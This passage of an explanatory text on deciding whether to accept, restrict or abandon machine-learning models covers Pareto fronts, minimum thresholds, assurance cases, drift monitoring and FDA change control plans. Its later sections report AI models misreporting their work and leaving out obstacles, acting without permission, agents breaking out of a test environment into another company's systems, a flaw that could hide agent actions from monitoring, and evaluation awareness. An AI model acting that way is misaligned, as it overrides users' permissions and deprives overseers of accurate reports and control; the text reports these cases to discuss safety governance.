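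A team can often discard some candidates before settling that question. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Discarding the dominated candidates leaves the Pareto front. All five of those models are on it, because each is the best on some score and so no other model can dominate it.

In a smaller, invented example with three classes, the detector is tested on city streets and country roads. Every 1,000 encounters include 700 pedestrians and 300 cyclists in the city, and 100 pedestrians, 100 cyclists and 800 deer on country roads. The loss is 10 for each person the detector misses and 1 for each deer.

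| Model | Pedestrians found (minimum 93%) | Cyclists found (minimum 90%) | Deer found (minimum 80%) | Loss in the city | Loss on country roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.0% | 91.0% | 84% | 480 | 248 |
| B | 94.0% | 96.0% | 83% | 540 | 236 |
| C | 93.5% | 91.5% | 95% | 710 | 190 |
| D | 95.5% | 94.0% | 88% | 495 | 201 |
| E | 95.0% | 93.5% | 86% | 545 | 227 |
| F | 92.5% | 98.0% | 97% | 585 | 119 |

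D dominates E, so the team can drop E no matter how important it considers deer. D is on the Pareto front, although it isn't the best on any measure. Of the models that pass, A has the lowest loss in the city and C has the lowest on country roads.

The city result is sensitive to the traffic mix. If 400 of the 1,000 encounters were with cyclists instead of 300, A's loss would be 540 and D's 510. A team unsure of its traffic figures could reasonably choose D, which is close to the best in both places.

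### Why the minimum comes first

Model F has by far the lowest loss on country roads, but it misses more pedestrians than the safety engineers allowed. If the team chose by loss alone, it would accept those misses in exchange for hitting fewer deer. To prevent this, the team first removes every model that fails a minimum threshold, and only then weighs the remaining models' scores against each other.

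F falls half a percentage point short of the pedestrian minimum, but on country roads it would miss fewer people in total than any other model because it is so good at finding cyclists. This is a serious argument that the sharp limit is arbitrary, and it supports changing the minimum rather than exempting F. If the safety engineers accept it, they should change the requirement for country roads and say why, and every candidate should then have to meet the new one. A developer comparing scores shouldn't decide alone to accept weaker pedestrian detection in exchange for better cyclist detection.

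### When no candidate passes

Another round makes sense when the team knows what caused the failures and hasn't yet dealt with it. In the sunlight example, retraining helped in bright sun but made the model worse at night, so it is reasonable to try a further round with more weight on night images. If three different remedies have each raised the score by a tenth of a point, a fourth round mostly gives the model another chance to pass by luck.

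The team could instead have kept the original model and removed bright sunlight from the operating domain. On the remaining images, that model's accuracy was 94.0%, with a lower confidence bound of 93.4%, which meets the threshold. But the car would then have to recognise bright sunlight, and a person would have to drive in those conditions. If the car missed one sunlit scene in five, the model would make about 26 more errors, and the lower bound would drop to just under 93%. The team would also have to confirm the result on new images, because it would have chosen the restriction after seeing which images failed.

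A third possibility is to add protection outside the model, such as a second sensor. If a camera model misses 8% of pedestrians, a radar misses 10%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss 0.8%. But their failures may be correlated. If 2% of pedestrians are small children beside parked cars, and both devices miss them, the pair misses at least 2%.

Human review can also miss a model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Suppose a screening model overlooks 100 of 1,000 tumours. A radiologist who reads every scan carefully might find 80 of those, while one who only glances at the scans marked "clear" might find 30. The team therefore has to test the model and the reviewer together, under the time pressure of a normal working day.

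Ending the project is the right choice when none of these options is likely to work at a price anyone would pay. The team should consider what would happen without the model. It should ignore what it has already spent, because it can't get that money back either way. Dropping a pedestrian detector leaves the driver in charge as before, whereas dropping a retinal screening system may leave many patients with no examination. If that is worse than using an imperfect system, the team has a reason to look harder for a restricted use.

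### Changing a requirement

A model's failure sometimes shows that a requirement is wrong. To distinguish correcting the requirement from weakening it so that the model passes, a team can ask whether it would make the same change if the model had already passed.

The requirement in the crossing example limited the detector's position error to 5 pixels, which allows a much larger error in centimetres for a distant pedestrian than for a near one. A limit of 50 centimetres at every distance would be a better requirement even if every candidate had met the old one. Adding a radar can also justify a looser limit on the camera model, if the safety engineers show that the whole car still meets its target.

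Lowering the requirement from 93% to 92% only because the best model reached 92% is not justified, and it raises the allowed misses from 7% to 8%, an increase of a seventh. Borg and colleagues applied a 3% limit to SMIRK's five-frame rule, although the written requirement implied 1%. The looser limit would need evidence that the system is still safe, such as simulations in which the car still stops in time.

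The question is easy to answer dishonestly, even to oneself, because after a failure everyone is looking for a reason. A few precautions help:

- Whoever is responsible for the safety of the whole system approves the change, not the developers.
- The old threshold and the failed result stay in the record.
- The team tests the model against the new requirement on data it hasn't used before.

Changes can also make a requirement stricter. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of AMLAS, engineers analyse the conditions in which a model failed verification. They may then revise the robustness requirements and collect more data to match.

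### When to stop improving

A model that meets every minimum can usually still get better. Another round is worth its cost if

n × r × c > K,

where n is the number of times people will use the model before its replacement, r the expected reduction in its failure rate, c the cost of one failure and K the cost of the round, including new test data and any delay.

The factory's very strict inspection model lets through 10 of every 300 defective parts. If the factory still has a million parts to make and 3% are defective, the model will miss 1,000 defective parts. Each missed part costs 200 euros in returns, and a round costs 40,000 euros.

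The engineers expect the first round to prevent 400 misses, which would save 80,000 euros, so they go ahead. It works as expected and leaves 600 misses. They expect a second round to prevent 150 of these, which would save only 30,000 euros, so they stop.

The estimate of r has to include the chance that a round achieves nothing. If a round makes the model worse, the factory can keep the old one, so that outcome counts as zero gain. Looking only one round ahead can also mislead. A new camera might save 30,000 euros at first but allow a second round that saves 80,000. Together the two rounds cost 80,000 euros and save 110,000, although the first looks like a loss on its own.

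This rule can't replace the minimum thresholds. If a small factory makes only 10,000 of these parts and its model misses half of the 300 defective ones, even a perfect repair would save only 30,000 euros, less than the cost of a round. Under the rule, the factory would stop immediately and be left with a model that is useless for inspection. The rule adds up losses over all uses and ignores how large the risk is in each one. The same problem would arise with a diagnostic model for a rare disease.

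When to stop also depends on who pays. If customers bear the cost of defective parts, the factory saves less by preventing them and will stop sooner. For risks to employees, the British rule of gross disproportion deliberately weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety. If the rule excused only costs of more than three times the benefit, an employer facing the second round's figures would have to carry out that round.

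### Assurance cases

The decision to accept, restrict or abandon a model needs a record that an outsider can check. An assurance case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some required property. When that property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. According to Paterson and colleagues, standards and regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control now require safety cases.

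Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which a goal is a claim and a solution is a piece of evidence. In the AMLAS pattern for a pedestrian detector, the top goal would be that the component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its stated environment. The argument then splits into parts about development and deployment, each of which divides into smaller goals until evidence such as a verification report can support them directly. The argument rests on an explicit assumption that the engineers derived the component's requirements correctly, which the safety case for the whole car has to justify.

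Writing down the assumptions behind a decision makes it clear when the decision no longer holds. If the case for accepting a model assumes daylight and the car maker starts selling the car for night driving, the case doesn't cover that use until somebody extends it.

A well-organised argument can still be wrong. Fourteen people died in 2006 when a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the fire hazard. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriately reusing an argument from another safety case can be dangerous, and they recommend explicit argument patterns to reduce that risk. A reviewer should therefore try to refute the case rather than check that every section is filled in.

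### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reports its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

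Both faults were regressions from GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the new model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

The same training had brought an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before a task was complete. A model that pushes through obstacles finishes more work but also oversteps more often, and Jain described the balance as difficult. OpenAI in effect set minimum standards for honesty and staying within scope, and extra persistence couldn't make up for missing them.

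OpenAI rejected this candidate without ending the project. It planned to investigate the cause of the regression and hoped to train further models from the same base model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. Developers rarely announce such decisions, though, and OpenAI gave up a launch, so the rejection is decent evidence that the company's internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of how strict those tests are. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse, so outsiders can't check how far it fell short or whether OpenAI had set the limits beforehand.

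### Safety cases before training continues

On the same day, OpenAI proposed making part of the acceptance decision much earlier. Training a model that can act on computer systems is itself a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then held back some larger reinforcement learning runs while it set higher requirements for their training environment, and restarted one on 28 August.

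OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Its guidelines cover the model's alignment, the containment of its agents and the monitoring of what they do. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the decision would work:

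1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The first team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president. Each of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

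A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

The dissent is a sensible response to the failure Haddon-Cave found, because it gives somebody the job of doubting the case. The vetoes are less independent than they look, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company. thezvi wants the board and technical staff to have vetoes too. He also worries that arguments that work through a list of risks can miss a risk nobody has listed. He thinks the proposal is far better than existing practice but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

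OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as nascent. OpenAI's guidelines are narrower than the 2024 proposal. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

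### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI separately paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent gained limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, after teams of agents had tried to break out and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

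Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The next day, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, so its similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour.

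Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. The fault may be much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have judged it more leniently. To tell which, one would need both models' scores on the same evaluations and the limit that applied to each.

### What reopens the loop after release

Even if a released model stays the same, its performance can decline because of drift, a change in the cases it receives or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict which Covid-19 patients in intensive care will die. These models are very sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. When beds are short and doctors admit only the sickest patients, the training data may not represent the patients the model now receives.

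A team can detect drift by labelling a random sample of cases from service every month. For a detector that was 94% accurate at release, it might check 1,000 images and investigate if 920 or fewer are right. False alarms would then occur in fewer than one month in 100. If accuracy fell to 91%, the check would have about an 88% chance of catching it in any given month. A fall to 92.5%, already below the threshold, would trigger an investigation in a little under a third of months, so the team should also watch the average over several months.

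The sample has to include cases the model classified as negative. When a retinal screening system clears a patient, nobody examines that patient further, so a missed case may go unnoticed for years. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 patients the system cleared had the disease. At that rate, a clinic that sent 300 randomly chosen cleared patients to a specialist would expect about 13 cases, and finding many more would be a warning sign.

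If a team accepted a component as failing at most once in 1,000 uses, one failure in the first 100 uses is only weak evidence that the true rate is higher, because at the accepted rate this would happen up to 10% of the time. Two failures would happen less than 0.5% of the time. But a single incident can justify withdrawing or restricting a model if it contradicts an assumption in the safety case, as when a camera and a radar that were assumed to fail independently both miss the same pedestrian.

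Updates also restart the cycle of testing and hardening, even when they change other parts of the system. A new X-ray machine changes the images a diagnostic model receives, and new tools change what a language model can do. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment, under EU rules, to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must revise the reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

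### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Medical regulation used to make regular retraining awkward. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so each useful retraining could mean another application. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The plan has three parts:

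- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, all within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with the acceptance criteria.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

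For a retinal screening system, a plan might permit retraining to support a new camera model. The protocol could require testing on photographs that the developers have never seen, taken from 1,000 new patients at five or more clinics. The lower confidence bounds for sensitivity and specificity would have to be above the original limits, and no age group could lose more than two percentage points. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer releases it and tells users what has changed; otherwise, the old model stays in use. The manufacturer can't relax a criterion after a failure without separate authorisation.

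These plans apply the main lesson about thresholds to every later round, but a rule that lets each update be two points worse than the one before would allow a loss of ten points over five updates. The protocol should therefore compare every update with the version the FDA originally authorised. It also has to limit the number of attempts or require stricter confidence levels, since a manufacturer that retrains every month will sometimes pass by luck.

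The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

A plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. If the manufacturer wants the retinal system to detect glaucoma as well, that changes the intended use, and the manufacturer has to apply again. If the system starts to fail and no listed change would fix the problem, the manufacturer has to restrict or withdraw the system while developing a new remedy and seeking authorisation for it.
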